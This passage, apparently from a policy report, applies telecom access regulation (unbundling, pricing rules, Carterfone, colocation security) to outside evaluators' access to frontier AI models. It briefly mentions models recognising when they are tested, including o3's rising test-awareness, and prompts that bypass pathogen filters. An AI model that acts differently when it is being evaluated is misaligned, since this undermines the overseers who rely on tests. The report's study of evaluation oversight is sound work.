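Britain had a similar problem with unbundled lines. BT's retail arm bought the complete IPStream service instead of leasing the lines, so Ofcom had no direct internal example of good service to use as a standard.

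The FCC's fallback suggests that where no employee provides a comparison, the lab should give a competent evaluator a meaningful opportunity to answer the agreed question. For example, if the question is whether a model recognizes when it is being tested, and only its activations can settle it, the lab should provide a way to read them. This standard is less precise than parity, so the lab and the evaluator will disagree about it more often. The European regulation leaves room for such a fallback because the access the Commission requests "may include but is not limited to" what employees have.

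The fallback also needs a limit on the work and expense it can require of a developer. It is usually reasonable to ask a developer to connect an evaluator's software to a stored model, which might take an engineer a few days, but usually not to train a new version of a frontier model for a single experiment.

### Measuring parity with four evaluators

OpenAI's program has four assessors, who might make a few dozen formal requests between them. The statistical test in the American plans is of little use with so few requests. If a lab is late on 5% of its employees' requests, the chance that it will be late on at least one of four similar requests from evaluators is 18.5%, even if it treats everyone alike, so one late response is weak evidence of unequal treatment. Two late responses would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is 1.4%.

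An evaluator may send a model thousands of prompts in a day, which is enough to compare her response times and error rates with those on a staff account. For rarer requests, such as permission to see a training dataset, an employee doing comparable work could file the same request through the usual internal process, and someone independent could compare how the two were handled. The employees who handle requests should not know which ones are part of the check.

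A lab and its evaluators could track at least the following:

| Measure | Comparison | How a lab could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Working days to fulfil a request | Time staff wait for the same permission | Marking a request complete after supplying only part of it |
| Share of requests refused or narrowed | Refusals to staff doing similar work | Discouraging requests before anyone files them |
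| Model versions withheld | Versions that comparable staff can use | Deleting versions before an evaluator asks |
| Query limits and response times | Limits and speeds on staff accounts | Slowing only the largest experiments |
| Interviews refused or supervised | Employees' freedom to talk to the same colleagues | Approving only people it has briefed |

The number of withheld versions matters because a model's behavior can change during training. Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. An evaluator with only the final version could not have seen that change. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine versions saved during training for similar reasons.

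These numbers need context. For example, refusals may be high because the evaluator asked for a lot of irrelevant material. Charnock and colleagues propose that a lab grant any additional request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it share that reason with the evaluator. Publishing these reasons would make refusal rates much easier to interpret. Transluce's planned record of its requests at OpenAI would provide some of the first data.

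Labs could also borrow the automatic consequences of the American plans, but extra evaluation time would be better than cash, because an evaluator that profited from delays would have a reason to complain about them. If a lab delivered a model version six working days late, the evaluation would run six days longer. If this happened before a launch, the lab would have to either delay the release or release the model with a public note that the evaluation was unfinished.

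An adjudicator like Britain's, with technical staff and a few days to decide each case, could handle disputes over individual requests. An outside adjudicator would be more independent than the executives and board committee that handle Transluce's complaints at OpenAI. The British example suggests that one could start work by agreement, before any legislature passed a law.

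## What access should cost and who should pay

An adjudicator who orders a lab to give an evaluator another week with a model must also decide who pays for the computing time. Telephone regulators faced the same question from the start, because a right to lease a line is of little use if the incumbent can charge whatever it likes. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 tied the price to cost but didn't define cost, and the companies and the FCC spent six years in court over what it meant.

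### Two ways to price a telephone line

The efficient component pricing rule sets the access price at the cost of providing access plus the profit the incumbent loses by granting it. In an invented example, an incumbent sells telephone service for $30 a month. The line costs it $10, and retail work such as billing and marketing costs $12, which leaves a profit of $8. If an entrant leases the line and takes the customer, the incumbent loses that profit, so:

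access price = $10 cost of access + $8 lost profit = $18

A shorter way to get the same figure is to subtract the retail cost the incumbent saves from the retail price ($30 − $12).

Supporters of the rule like how it selects entrants. A company that can do the retail work for $11 can pay $18 for the line, charge $29.50 and keep 50 cents. A company that needs $14 for the same work would have total costs of $32 and stay out. The incumbent also earns $8 whether it serves the customer or leases the line, so it has little to gain from obstructing the entrant.

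But the $8 may be monopoly profit. *Price Squeezes in New Zealand Competition Law* (Scott, 2021) gives an extreme example. A monopolist charges $100 for a service that costs it $10 for the network and $30 for everything else. The component price is $100 minus $30, or $70, which is seven times the cost of access. An equally efficient rival that pays $70 for access and $30 for everything else can't undercut the monopolist without losing money.

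Incremental-cost pricing ignores the incumbent's lost profit. It sets the price at the long-run cost that an efficient firm would incur to provide access, plus a share of common costs such as the head office. Suppose that a line costs $600 to install. An annual charge of 20% covers wear and a return for investors, running costs are $36 a year, and common costs add 10%:

($600 × 20% + $36) × 1.10 ÷ 12 = $14.30 a month

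If the incumbent again charges customers $30 and spends $12 on retail work, the component price for this line is still $18, because the price depends only on those two figures. A line that costs more to provide earns the incumbent less profit, so the price includes less compensation for lost profit.

At an access price of $14.30, the company that needs $14 for retail work can enter, because its total costs of $28.30 are below the $30 retail price. Supporters of component pricing object that this wastes resources, since the incumbent does the same work for $12. But its entry may push the retail price down, which component pricing does nothing to encourage. The choice between the rules therefore depends largely on whether the retail price is already close to cost, and in most local telephone markets of the 1990s nobody could be sure that it was.

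### Clear against Telecom New Zealand

Clear Communications wanted to offer local calls to businesses in New Zealand, and its customers had to be able to reach people on Telecom's network. The two companies began negotiating in 1991, as the New Zealand Court of Appeal's *Commerce Commission v Telecom Corporation of New Zealand Limited* (2009) recounts. Telecom wanted a price based on component pricing, but Clear refused to pay it, arguing that this would make Clear underwrite Telecom's existing profits.

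Clear sued under New Zealand's competition law. The High Court ruled for Telecom in 1992, and the Court of Appeal ruled for Clear in 1993. In October 1994 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, ruled for Telecom.

The Privy Council accepted component pricing as a model of what a firm would charge if rivals could enter its market easily. It acknowledged that Telecom's price might include monopoly profit at first, but it expected competition from Clear to reduce that profit. It also noted that the government could control prices under another part of the same law. Clear had also failed to prove that Telecom was earning monopoly profits, which would be hard to do without access to Telecom's accounts.

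William Baumol, an economist who helped develop the rule, had testified in the case. Baumol and Sidak (1995), in *The Pricing of Inputs Sold to Competitors*, welcomed the judgment but conceded that component pricing alone doesn't guarantee results that serve the public, and that something else must hold down the retail price. In the first example, capping the retail price at $24 would cut the component price from $18 to $12. New Zealand had no such cap at the time, though Telecom did tell the Privy Council that it shouldn't try to recover monopoly profit from Clear, because the government could impose price controls if it did.

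The judgment didn't set a price, so the companies still had to negotiate one after more than three years of dispute. Scott reports that their eventual agreement contained no component pricing, and that New Zealand banned the rule by regulation in 2001.

### The American cost method

In 1996 the FCC told state regulators to use a form of incremental-cost pricing. They had to price each part of the network as if an efficient company were building it now with the best available technology, keeping only the locations of the incumbent's existing buildings. The FCC rejected component pricing because it "simply takes prices as given".

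The incumbents wanted prices based on what they had actually spent. Beynon reports that a federal appeals court partly agreed in July 2000. It let regulators use current costs, but not the costs of an imaginary network, because Congress was "dealing with reality".

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2002, in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC*. Justice Souter pointed out that a merchant asked what his goods cost may quote today's wholesale price instead of what he paid for them. Prices based on past spending would also make entrants pay for the incumbents' old mistakes, and would rely on accounts that the incumbents kept themselves. An FCC audit had found that the largest companies' books might overstate their costs by about $5 billion.

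The incumbents also argued that cheap leases would discourage entrants from building anything. Souter answered with an example. Suppose the parts of a network that are hardest to duplicate rent for $100 and a switch rents for $10, but an entrant can supply its own switch for $7. It can enter for $107. If the regulator raises the $100 rent to $110 to cover the incumbent's inefficiency, an entrant that can afford only $107 stays out and never builds its cheaper switch.

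The Court ruled that the FCC's method was reasonable, without deciding whether it was the best. It also relied on the deference to agencies that it abandoned in 2024, so a regulator that invented a price formula for AI evaluations could expect closer review.

The method worked more smoothly in practice than one would expect from the lawsuits. Each side usually brought its own economic model to the state regulator, which took some figures from one and some from the other. Beynon notes that most states used the FCC's method voluntarily while the courts had suspended it. She argues that the FCC could have recommended the method instead of imposing it and avoided more than two years of litigation over its authority.

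### The risk of sunk investment

The most serious objection to cost-based prices is that they ignore the risk a company takes when it buries a cable, which it can't dig up and sell if customers leave. *Mandatory Unbundling and Irreversible Investment in Telecom Networks* (Pindyck, 2004), a study that Verizon commissioned, makes this objection.

If an incumbent bought a switch for $1 million and the same switch now costs $800,000, the regulator bases the rent on the lower price, and the incumbent never recovers the $200,000 difference. A similar 20% fall in the cost of installing a line, from $600 to $480, would cut the monthly price in the example from $14.30 to $12.10.

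The other part concerns the entrant's freedom to leave. An entrant can lease a line when business is good and return it when business is bad, while the incumbent owns the line throughout. If the line stood idle for a quarter of its life and the incumbent's costs stayed the same, the incumbent would need about $19.07 for each month of rent to break even, which is more than the component price. *Real Options*, a book on pricing investment risk, records a much larger estimate from Jerry Hausman, an economist whose evidence the incumbents sponsored. He told the FCC that the proper price was at least two times, and probably more than three times, the price its approach produced, but the FCC was not persuaded.

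The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the method allowed for risk, because a state regulator could permit a higher return or a faster write-off if the incumbent proved it needed one. In the example, raising the annual charge from 20% to 25% lifts the price to $17.05, so much of the dispute is about the size of that charge. The Court also noted that ordinary lines, which made up about 48% of network plant, were not becoming obsolete quickly.

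Pindyck's argument is sound for a risky new investment, such as fiber in a neighborhood that may not want it, but much weaker for an old copper line to a house that has had a telephone for decades. Regulators can also deal with the risk by offering a lower rent to entrants that sign long leases. *Pricing Capital Under Mandatory Unbundling and Facilities Sharing* shows how regulators can use a formula to charge entrants for their flexibility.

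### Deutsche Telekom's margin squeeze

A regulator that controls only the access price can still leave an entrant with no room to compete. In 2003 the European Commission fined Deutsche Telekom, the German incumbent, €12.6 million for a margin squeeze. A margin squeeze happens when a company that supplies its own competitors sets its wholesale and retail prices so close that an equally efficient rival can't make a profit. From 1998 to 2001, Deutsche Telekom charged rivals more to lease a line than it charged its own customers for service over one. Its retail prices were later higher than its wholesale prices, but the difference was still too small to cover its own retail costs.

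Deutsche Telekom replied that the German regulator had approved its wholesale prices. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2010 because the company could have raised its retail prices and widened the gap.

In the first example, a wholesale price of $18 and a retail price of $30 leave exactly the $12 that an equally efficient entrant needs to break even. If the incumbent cuts its retail price to $28 but not its wholesale price, the entrant loses $2 a month on each customer. Under component pricing, therefore, any retail price cut without a matching wholesale cut creates a margin squeeze.

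The New Zealand courts returned to the subject after the Commerce Commission, the country's competition authority, accused Telecom of overcharging rivals for high-speed data links. The Commission alleged that Telecom had charged more than even component pricing allowed, according to the New Zealand Court of Appeal's judgment in *Telecom v Commerce Commission* (2012). Scott says the court went further and held that following the component pricing rule was no defense. He calls the result the world's strictest law against margin squeezes, while American law has almost stopped recognizing them as an offense. Critics of the strict approach reasonably worry that an incumbent may keep its retail prices high to avoid being accused of a margin squeeze.

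### Calls to internet providers

When a customer of one local telephone company called a customer of another, the caller's company paid the other a fee for each minute. The fee looked fair for ordinary calls because they went both ways in roughly equal numbers and the payments mostly canceled out. It worked badly once people started using the telephone network to reach the internet in the late 1990s.

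Dial-up internet calls lasted for hours, and customers always called the internet provider, never the reverse. An entrant that signed up an internet provider could collect fees from the incumbent whenever the incumbent's customers called that provider. At a hypothetical fee of 0.3 cents a minute, a customer who spent 60 hours a month online would cost the incumbent $10.80, perhaps most of what that customer paid for local service.

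Beynon writes that in February 1999 the FCC classified these calls as interstate but still let state regulators decide whether companies had to pay for them. Both sides sued, and in 2000 the D.C. Circuit sent the matter back to the FCC because the agency hadn't adequately explained the classification.

A price per prompt could cause similar trouble for AI evaluations. An evaluator who has AI agents write her tests might send a million short prompts that cost little to answer, while another might run a few hundred steering experiments that each need an engineer's help to set up. Charging each evaluator for the computing time and staff hours she uses would be fairer.

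### Mexico's price for incoming calls

When someone in the United States calls Mexico, the American phone company pays a Mexican company to deliver the call. Under Mexican rules, the company that sent the most calls to a country negotiated this price for every Mexican company. That company was Telmex, the incumbent, so its rivals could not offer American companies a lower price.

The United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Talks in 2000 and 2001 helped lower prices inside Mexico but left the international price in dispute, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). A WTO panel took up the case in April 2002 and ruled two years later. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting Telecommunications Services*, the panel found that Mexico had failed to ensure cost-based prices for these calls, prevent anticompetitive practices, and ensure reasonable access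 to its networks.

Mexico's position on costs was weak. The United States told the panel in its USTR submission that Mexico had offered no evidence of what delivering a call cost and had relied on international benchmarks instead. Clear lost partly because it couldn't prove what was in Telecom's prices. The company that keeps the accounts should therefore have to produce the cost figures, and a lab that says an evaluation would be too expensive should likewise have to show its costs.

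*Mexico*, a commentary on the ruling, criticizes the panel for choosing one version of incremental cost without particular expertise in the subject. The June 2004 settlement avoided that problem by not fixing a number. USTR reported that Mexico would repeal the rules that prevented its companies from negotiating separately and allow resale of international service by 2005.

### Starting before the price is settled

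Clear's dispute shows how an argument about price can hold up access for years. A regulator can prevent this by setting an interim rate and correcting it later. For example, if an entrant leases 1,000 lines at an interim rate of $16 a month and the regulator settles on $14.30 ten months later, the incumbent refunds $1.70 per line per month, or $17,000 in all, preferably with interest. If the final price is higher than $16, the entrant pays the difference.

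In 1996 the FCC published default prices that states could use as interim rates until they had a proper cost study. The District of Columbia's regulator adopted them that November, three months after the FCC issued its rules. For calls exchanged between networks, the rules also required states to adjust past payments if the final rate differed from the interim one.

Interim rates would suit AI evaluations even better, because an entrant that starts six months late can still sell telephone service for years, while an evaluator who misses the weeks before a launch has lost the chance to test the model before release. The lab could provide access immediately and record the computing time and staff hours used, and an adjudicator could decide afterwards how much each side should pay.

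The interim price for a nonprofit evaluator should probably be zero. A small evaluator may not be able to pay $50,000 up front, while a lab with billions of dollars in revenue can easily wait a few months for it.

### What it costs to host an evaluator

Few of the costs of evaluator access are public. The best figure is the roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI gave METR to analyze the Hugging Face attack. Companies usually value credits at the price customers pay, so OpenAI's actual cost is uncertain. It was less than $400,000 if OpenAI had spare computers, and closer to the full amount if it had to turn paying customers away.

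There are only hints of how much time engineers spend helping outside evaluators. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on answers to more than two dozen questions that METR asked Anthropic for an earlier review, and nine OpenAI researchers spoke with the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Neither company has said how many hours this took. There also appear to be no published figures for the cost of the secure rooms and equipment that evaluators use, or for the cost of delaying a model's release because of an outside evaluation.

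The table below applies incremental-cost pricing to an imaginary six-week evaluation. Only the computing figure has any basis in a real case.

| Cost to the lab | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Same as METR's credits from OpenAI | $400,000 |
| Engineers' time | Two engineers at half time, $10,000 per full week of work | $60,000 |
| Secure room and equipment | Six weeks' share of the cost | $40,000 |
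| Common costs | 10% of the above | $50,000 |
| Total | | $550,000 |

The evaluator also has to pay its own staff. Six people at $5,000 a week each would cost $180,000 over six weeks, bringing the full cost to $730,000. Insurance could add to this, since an evaluator that approved a dangerous model might be sued. The FRONTIER Act would largely remove that cost by making licensed verifiers immune from suits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

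The table leaves out the cost of training the model. A telephone company needs to charge rent on its lines to recover what it spent on them, especially if a rival has taken the customer. An evaluator who runs tests on a model doesn't stop the lab from selling it, so the lab can still recover its training costs from customers.

Delay is harder to deal with. If a model would earn $3 million a day and an evaluation delays its release by five days, the lab collects $15 million later than planned. Most customers will probably still buy the model, so the lab mainly loses the business that goes to competitors in the meantime. It can often avoid this loss by giving evaluators access during training. Charging evaluators for delay would reward a lab for handing the model over at the last minute.

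### Charging for an honest finding

Component pricing would be a bad rule for evaluations. Under that rule, the access fee includes any profit the lab loses by granting access, so an evaluator that found a problem would have to compensate the lab for the sales it lost as a result.

The component price would be highest for the models most likely to be dangerous. In the earlier example of a lab's incentives, an adverse finding cost the lab $500 million. A lab that saw a 10% chance of such a finding expected to lose $14 million overall by giving full access. Its component price would be that loss plus the $550,000 cost of hosting, or $14.55 million. A lab that saw a 5% chance expected to gain $13 million, so its component price would be negative, and it would pay the evaluator $12.45 million to come in.

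If the lab waited for the result before sending the bill, an evaluator who found a serious flaw would owe more than $500 million.

The argument for compensating lost profit also doesn't apply to safety evaluation. When an entrant takes a customer from a telephone company, the customer still gets telephone service, and the question is which company can supply it more cheaply. When buyers abandon a model because an evaluator has shown that it is unsafe, the lab loses profit it would have earned only because buyers didn't know about the danger, so the evaluator shouldn't have to repay it.

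The damage from a leaked trade secret comes from carelessness, whether or not the report is true. A contract could make the evaluator liable for such a leak without making it liable for its conclusions.

### Four possible payers

An entrant could pay for its lines with income from its customers. An evaluator usually has no such income, because its work mostly benefits members of the public who never hire it, so someone else has to cover at least part of the cost.

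| Payer | Independence from the lab | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | Weak if the lab chooses the evaluator and can replace it | Large, since labs can easily afford it |
| The evaluator, from donations | Good, unless donors have ties to labs | Small and uncertain |
| Public budget | Good, but exposed to political pressure | Depends on yearly spending decisions |
| Levy on all labs | Good if a public body distributes the money | Large, and can grow with the industry |

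OpenAI says in its account of external testing that it offers outside assessors payment or free use of its models, that some decline the money, and that no payment depends on the results. That last condition is valuable, but a verifier paid by the lab still has a reason to soften its report so that it will be hired again. If it earns $2 million a year from one lab and hopes to keep the work for five more years, it risks losing $10 million by writing a harsh report, even if the lab pays this year's fee in full.

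A lab that both pays the evaluator's fee and sells it computing power could also create something like a margin squeeze. If the lab pays $500,000 for the six-week evaluation above and charges $400,000 for computing, the evaluator has $100,000 left for staff who cost $180,000. It must then cut the work short or lose money.

Evaluators could pay for their own work with donations. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from labs for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing credits. This makes it harder for a lab to punish METR by withholding a fee, but a lab could still withdraw the credits, which are valuable too. Donations also can't easily pay for continuous assessment of every frontier lab, and a donor may own shares in one of them.

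Government funding would mean evaluators don't depend on labs or donors for money. The European Commission can hire experts through ordinary procurement, so the EU would presumably pay them. The main weakness is that a government may cut the budget when it wants a domestic lab to move faster or depends on that lab's models.

A regulator could charge all the labs a levy to pay for evaluations and assign the evaluators itself. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties apply to developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A levy of 0.1% of that minimum spending would raise about $3.3 million a year from each lab. Five labs would pay about $16.7 million a year, enough for 22 evaluations at $730,000 each. Labs would still lobby over the rate, and the regulator would need protection from their influence when choosing evaluators.

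Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, standard terms that stop labs from shopping for a favorable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditing firms. These measures would help no matter who pays for the audits, because an evaluator who hopes to work at the lab has a reason to be lenient even if the government pays her.

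The U.S. House bill leaves payment mostly to the labs. A lab may pay the auditor that checks its compliance each year, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The lab and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so Goodfire could not audit Anthropic while Anthropic kept that stake.

The bill's section on licensed verifiers has no matching ban on pay tied to results. It leaves the matter to conflict-of-interest rules that the Under Secretary would write, and verifiers would have to report where their money comes from. Congress should add the ban to that section, since a verifier's verdict matters more to a lab than an auditor's. The bill would also require a yearly report to Congress on how independent the verifiers are.

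The large labs would also pay the government a fee, but only to cover the cost of running a register of developers. Congress could expand the fee to pay for the verifiers' work as well.

Labs should probably still pay the direct costs of access, such as computing and engineers' time. A legal duty would prevent them from withdrawing this help after a bad report, and paying for it would give them a reason to make access efficient. The levy could fund the evaluators' salaries. To discourage wasteful requests, the regulator could set a computing budget for each evaluation and ask the evaluator to justify anything beyond it.

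## Security objections to access

A lab that recovers every dollar an evaluation costs can still refuse access on the ground that it is unsafe. The security objection has four parts:

1. Outside access creates a risk of serious harm.
2. No safeguard short of refusal reduces that risk enough.
3. The harm would outweigh anything the outsiders might achieve or discover.
4. The firm knows its own systems best, so it should decide whether access is safe.

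AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system until 1984, made similar arguments for decades about equipment it had not supplied. Regulators, engineers and a jury eventually tested those arguments.

### The Hush-a-Phone and the Carterfone

AT&T forbade customers to attach other companies' devices to its telephones, and cut off service to those who did. The rule had a reasonable basis, because a telephone sends electrical signals into a shared network.

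The Hush-a-Phone was a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear the speaker. It did not damage the network. At FCC hearings in 1950, AT&T argued that the cup distorted speech and gave the person at the other end a "lousy telephone call", according to the website History of Computer Communications. The FCC sided with AT&T in December 1955. Eleven months later, the D.C. Circuit set that decision aside in *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States* (1956), holding that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". AT&T had stretched the idea of harm beyond network damage to include a muffled call, which the caller could fix by taking the cup off.

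The FCC then told AT&T to allow any device that didn't harm the company's staff, its equipment or other customers. AT&T rewrote its rule but still barred customers from connecting other communication systems, such as private radios. The new rule prohibited the Carterfone, which the Texas inventor Thomas Carter had begun selling in 1959. An operator placed an ordinary telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle, and the device relayed the conversation to and from a two-way radio.

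AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the system because it was responsible for the whole. It said that outside equipment would divide the responsibility for faults, and that the makers of this equipment would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) found no adequate evidence for either claim. AT&T could keep improving its network and publish new standards, and the owner of an outdated device would have to rebuild it or stop using it.

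The FCC's main complaint was that AT&T's rule banned harmless devices along with harmful ones. AT&T could still ban harmful devices and set reasonable technical standards. The Supreme Court of California later read the FCC's decision as requiring evidence that a device harmed the network or probably would, not just that it might.

### AT&T's protective box

In October 1968, AT&T proposed terms that let customers attach other companies' equipment, but only through a "protective connecting arrangement", a box that AT&T would supply, install and maintain at the customer's expense. AT&T also insisted on supplying the unit that sent control signals, such as dialing, into the network. Opponents complained to the FCC that AT&T was again assuming harm in advance. In *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), the FCC let the terms take effect without approving them, with one commissioner dissenting.

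According to the Second Circuit's *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), AT&T's own review group thought technical standards were feasible. AT&T said it required a protective connecting box instead partly because enforcing standards against its competitors might create antitrust problems, and partly because a well-made device could do as much damage as a poorly made one if it was installed badly. It conceded that it had no "statistically meaningful" data on harm from outside equipment.

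The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The panel of 15 included executives from AT&T and its research arm, Bell Labs, as well as people from computer companies and a railroad. The panel concluded in *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) that uncontrolled connection would be harmful. Outside equipment could put hazardous voltages on the lines, send signals that were too strong, unbalance the lines electrically, or send the wrong control signals.

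But the panel found two adequate ways to prevent this, which the FCC could use separately or together. One was AT&T's box, and the other was technical standards with enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance. People with ordinary technical skills could understand and apply such standards.

In the *Litton* case, AT&T described the study as finding its box appropriate "on balance". But the chairman of the Academy's computer science board had written in his covering letter to the FCC that the choice depended on economic and social considerations outside the study. AT&T executives sat on the panel, so its finding that certification would work is good evidence that AT&T's box was not the only safe option.

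### Registration in place of permission

In 1975 and 1976, the FCC adopted a registration program. Once a manufacturer had shown that a model of telephone or answering machine met the technical specifications, customers could connect any unit of that model directly. They could still attach unregistered equipment through AT&T's box. The telephone companies' own equipment had to meet the same requirements.

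Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the program before the Fourth Circuit in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). By then, much of their case was about money. Bell first estimated that including its own equipment would cost $300 million in the first year, then lowered the estimate to $94 million after the FCC simplified the rules. State regulators worried about losing the high charges on business equipment that kept household service cheap. The court upheld the program by two votes to one. The dissenting judge thought ordinary households might pay for it, and saw no reason to start testing telephone company equipment after about a hundred years of use.

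The Fourth Circuit also noted that telephone companies bought a substantial share of their terminal equipment from independent manufacturers. In remote or hazardous areas, their terms sometimes required customers to connect equipment from other suppliers. It seems unlikely that such equipment became dangerous only when a customer bought it directly.

The FCC eventually found that various users had long connected outside equipment without the box, with no demonstrated harm to the network. A jury decided that AT&T had defended the box in bad faith to shut out competitors such as Litton, which sold business telephone systems. The jury awarded Litton more than $90 million, which antitrust law tripled, and the Second Circuit upheld the verdict.

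AT&T's engineers were right that equipment needed some control, and the FCC could misjudge a particular device. In a 1974 dispute over the Phonemate answering machine, the FCC assumed that four batteries couldn't harm the network, but according to History of Computer Communications, a design mistake meant that they could. AT&T also feared that only it could make connections safe and that it would lose the ability to manage its network, but neither fear came true. A court first rejected AT&T's reasoning in the 1956 Hush-a-Phone ruling, but the ruling on registration didn't come until 1977, so AT&T kept much of its control for another two decades.

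### Cages, escorts and separate entrances

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 brought rivals' equipment and technicians into the incumbents' buildings. This raised questions of security as well as property, because a visiting technician might unplug the wrong cable and cut off thousands of customers. Incumbents therefore often made entrants rent locked wire cages for their equipment, and some insisted on escorting technicians. These precautions raised entrants' costs, and waiting for an escort in the middle of the night could delay service to their customers.

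In March 1999, the FCC ordered incumbents to offer space without cages and to let entrants' technicians in at any hour without an escort. Incumbents could use cameras, electronic badges and security training, but could not hold entrants to stricter rules than they applied to their own staff and contractors. Beynon adds that entrants could put equipment "in any unused space" and incumbents could not confine them to a separate room.

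The D.C. Circuit thought this went too far. In 2000 it found that the FCC had given "no good reason" for letting entrants choose the location or for forbidding isolated rooms, and no good explanation for banning separate entrances.

The FCC's revised 2001 rules were a sensible compromise. An incumbent could require an entrant to use separate space if it had a legitimate security concern, or an operational reason unrelated to competition. The space couldn't cost the entrant materially more or take longer to provide, and the incumbent's own affiliates had to accept the same separation. Similar conditions applied to building a separate entrance. Incumbents still could not require escorts.

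### Why AI models are a harder case

A lab can't recall a stolen model the way AT&T could disconnect a faulty answering machine, because a thief can copy the weights, strip out the safety training and run the model indefinitely. A regulator who waited for proof of actual harm before allowing precautions would therefore act too late.

An evaluator's findings can be dangerous too. If she discovers a prompt that bypasses a model's filters on pathogens, an attacker who learned of it could use it the same day, while the lab might need weeks to fix the weakness.

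Evaluators may also be easier to steal from than labs, because a small nonprofit can't match a large lab's security budget. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defense and security think tank RUSI, describes a 2025 theft that reached many companies through a trusted supplier. The thieves stole login tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to take data from its customers' Salesforce accounts.

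The closest precedent involving outside researchers is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta distributed the model to approved researchers that February, and the full weights later appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

This is a serious objection to giving evaluators copies of the weights. Suppose a lab faces a 2% chance each year that someone steals its weights, and it sends copies to five evaluators who each face a 3% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

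1 − 0.98 × 0.97⁵ ≈ 15.8%

If the evaluators instead work on the lab's computers and each adds only a 0.1% chance, the total is:

1 − 0.98 × 0.999⁵ ≈ 2.5%

If a theft would do $10 billion of damage, giving evaluators copies of the weights adds $1.38 billion a year in expected losses, while having them work on the lab's computers adds about $49 million. An evaluation program with a 1% chance each year of preventing an equally costly accident would be worth $100 million a year, which is enough to justify work on the lab's computers but not the copies. These figures are invented, but they show that the claim that only refusing access is safe depends heavily on whether the weights leave the lab.

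Refusing evaluators access would still leave some risk, represented by the 2% in the example. Labs already trust many employees and contractors with sensitive information, and US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. A fair assessment would compare the risk evaluators would add with the risk labs already accept from other people.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

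Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of access create which risks. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including people from labs, evaluators and governments. Google supported the project.

They rated a risk high if the access is a main means of attack and the attack would be much harder without it, medium if the access helps an attacker significantly, and low if it helps only a little or indirectly. The table gives the main ratings, with a dash where they saw no relevant risk.

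| Access to | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Internals, reading only | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
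| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

They concluded that every kind of access carries some risk and that permission to change a model's internals carries the most. They also warned that stolen passwords and forgotten accounts make every other risk worse. Both are common problems with well-known remedies, such as hardware security keys and logins that expire automatically.

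A lab could easily misuse the ratings. They measure how much each kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is. Ordinary prompting gets a high rating for bypassing safeguards, yet labs sell that access to the public, so a high rating alone isn't a reason to refuse access. The row for reading internals also combines activations with weights. Someone who downloads the weights has the whole model, whereas an evaluator who records a few activations on the lab's computer does not. The row's high rating for theft is therefore little evidence of the theft risk from recording activations.

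The paper describes its ratings as indicative and acknowledges that its examples don't necessarily involve evaluators. It also excludes government regulators, so the matrix doesn't directly cover an inspection by the European Commission.

### Safeguards and which ones labs have tried

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, and researchers at GovAI discuss ways to give evaluators deep access without giving them a copy of the model, including work at the lab's offices, secure rooms, remote queries and vetting.

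Labs have tried on-site work the most. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic provides company equipment to METR's team, so it does not have to trust the security of METR's laptops.

A stricter option is a secure room, where the evaluator leaves her phone outside and uses a computer with no internet connection, and someone checks whatever she wants to take away. No lab appears to have published an account of an evaluator studying a frontier model's internals this way.

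With remote queries, the evaluator sends an instruction such as "run these 500 texts and record the activations in layer 40". The lab's computers run it and return the results, and the weights stay on those computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service based at Northeastern University, already lets researchers do this with models whose weights are public. That is good evidence that the method works, but not that it would protect a secret model from a determined thief. Goodfire's work at OpenAI may become the first substantial test on a closed model, though OpenAI hasn't explained how Goodfire's software will connect to the internals.

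Labs also have some experience with vetting. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, which began in February 2026, checks cybersecurity researchers before letting them use more permissive models. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening evaluators' staff and running sensitive work in "trusted execution environments", protected areas of a computer that shield data during processing.

Most of these safeguards require the evaluator to work on the lab's own systems, where the lab can watch what she does. This helps prevent theft but can compromise the evaluation.

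### The conflict over logging

Suppose an expert appointed by the European Commission spends a week testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. The lab wants a record of everything she does so that it would notice if she, or a thief using her password, tried to copy the weights. RUSI's proposed controls include such session logging and reviews of query patterns.

The same record would show the lab the evaluator's questions. The lab could then train the model to refuse those questions without fixing the underlying problem, or work out which safeguard the Commission suspects. Even if it did neither, nobody outside the lab could be sure of that.

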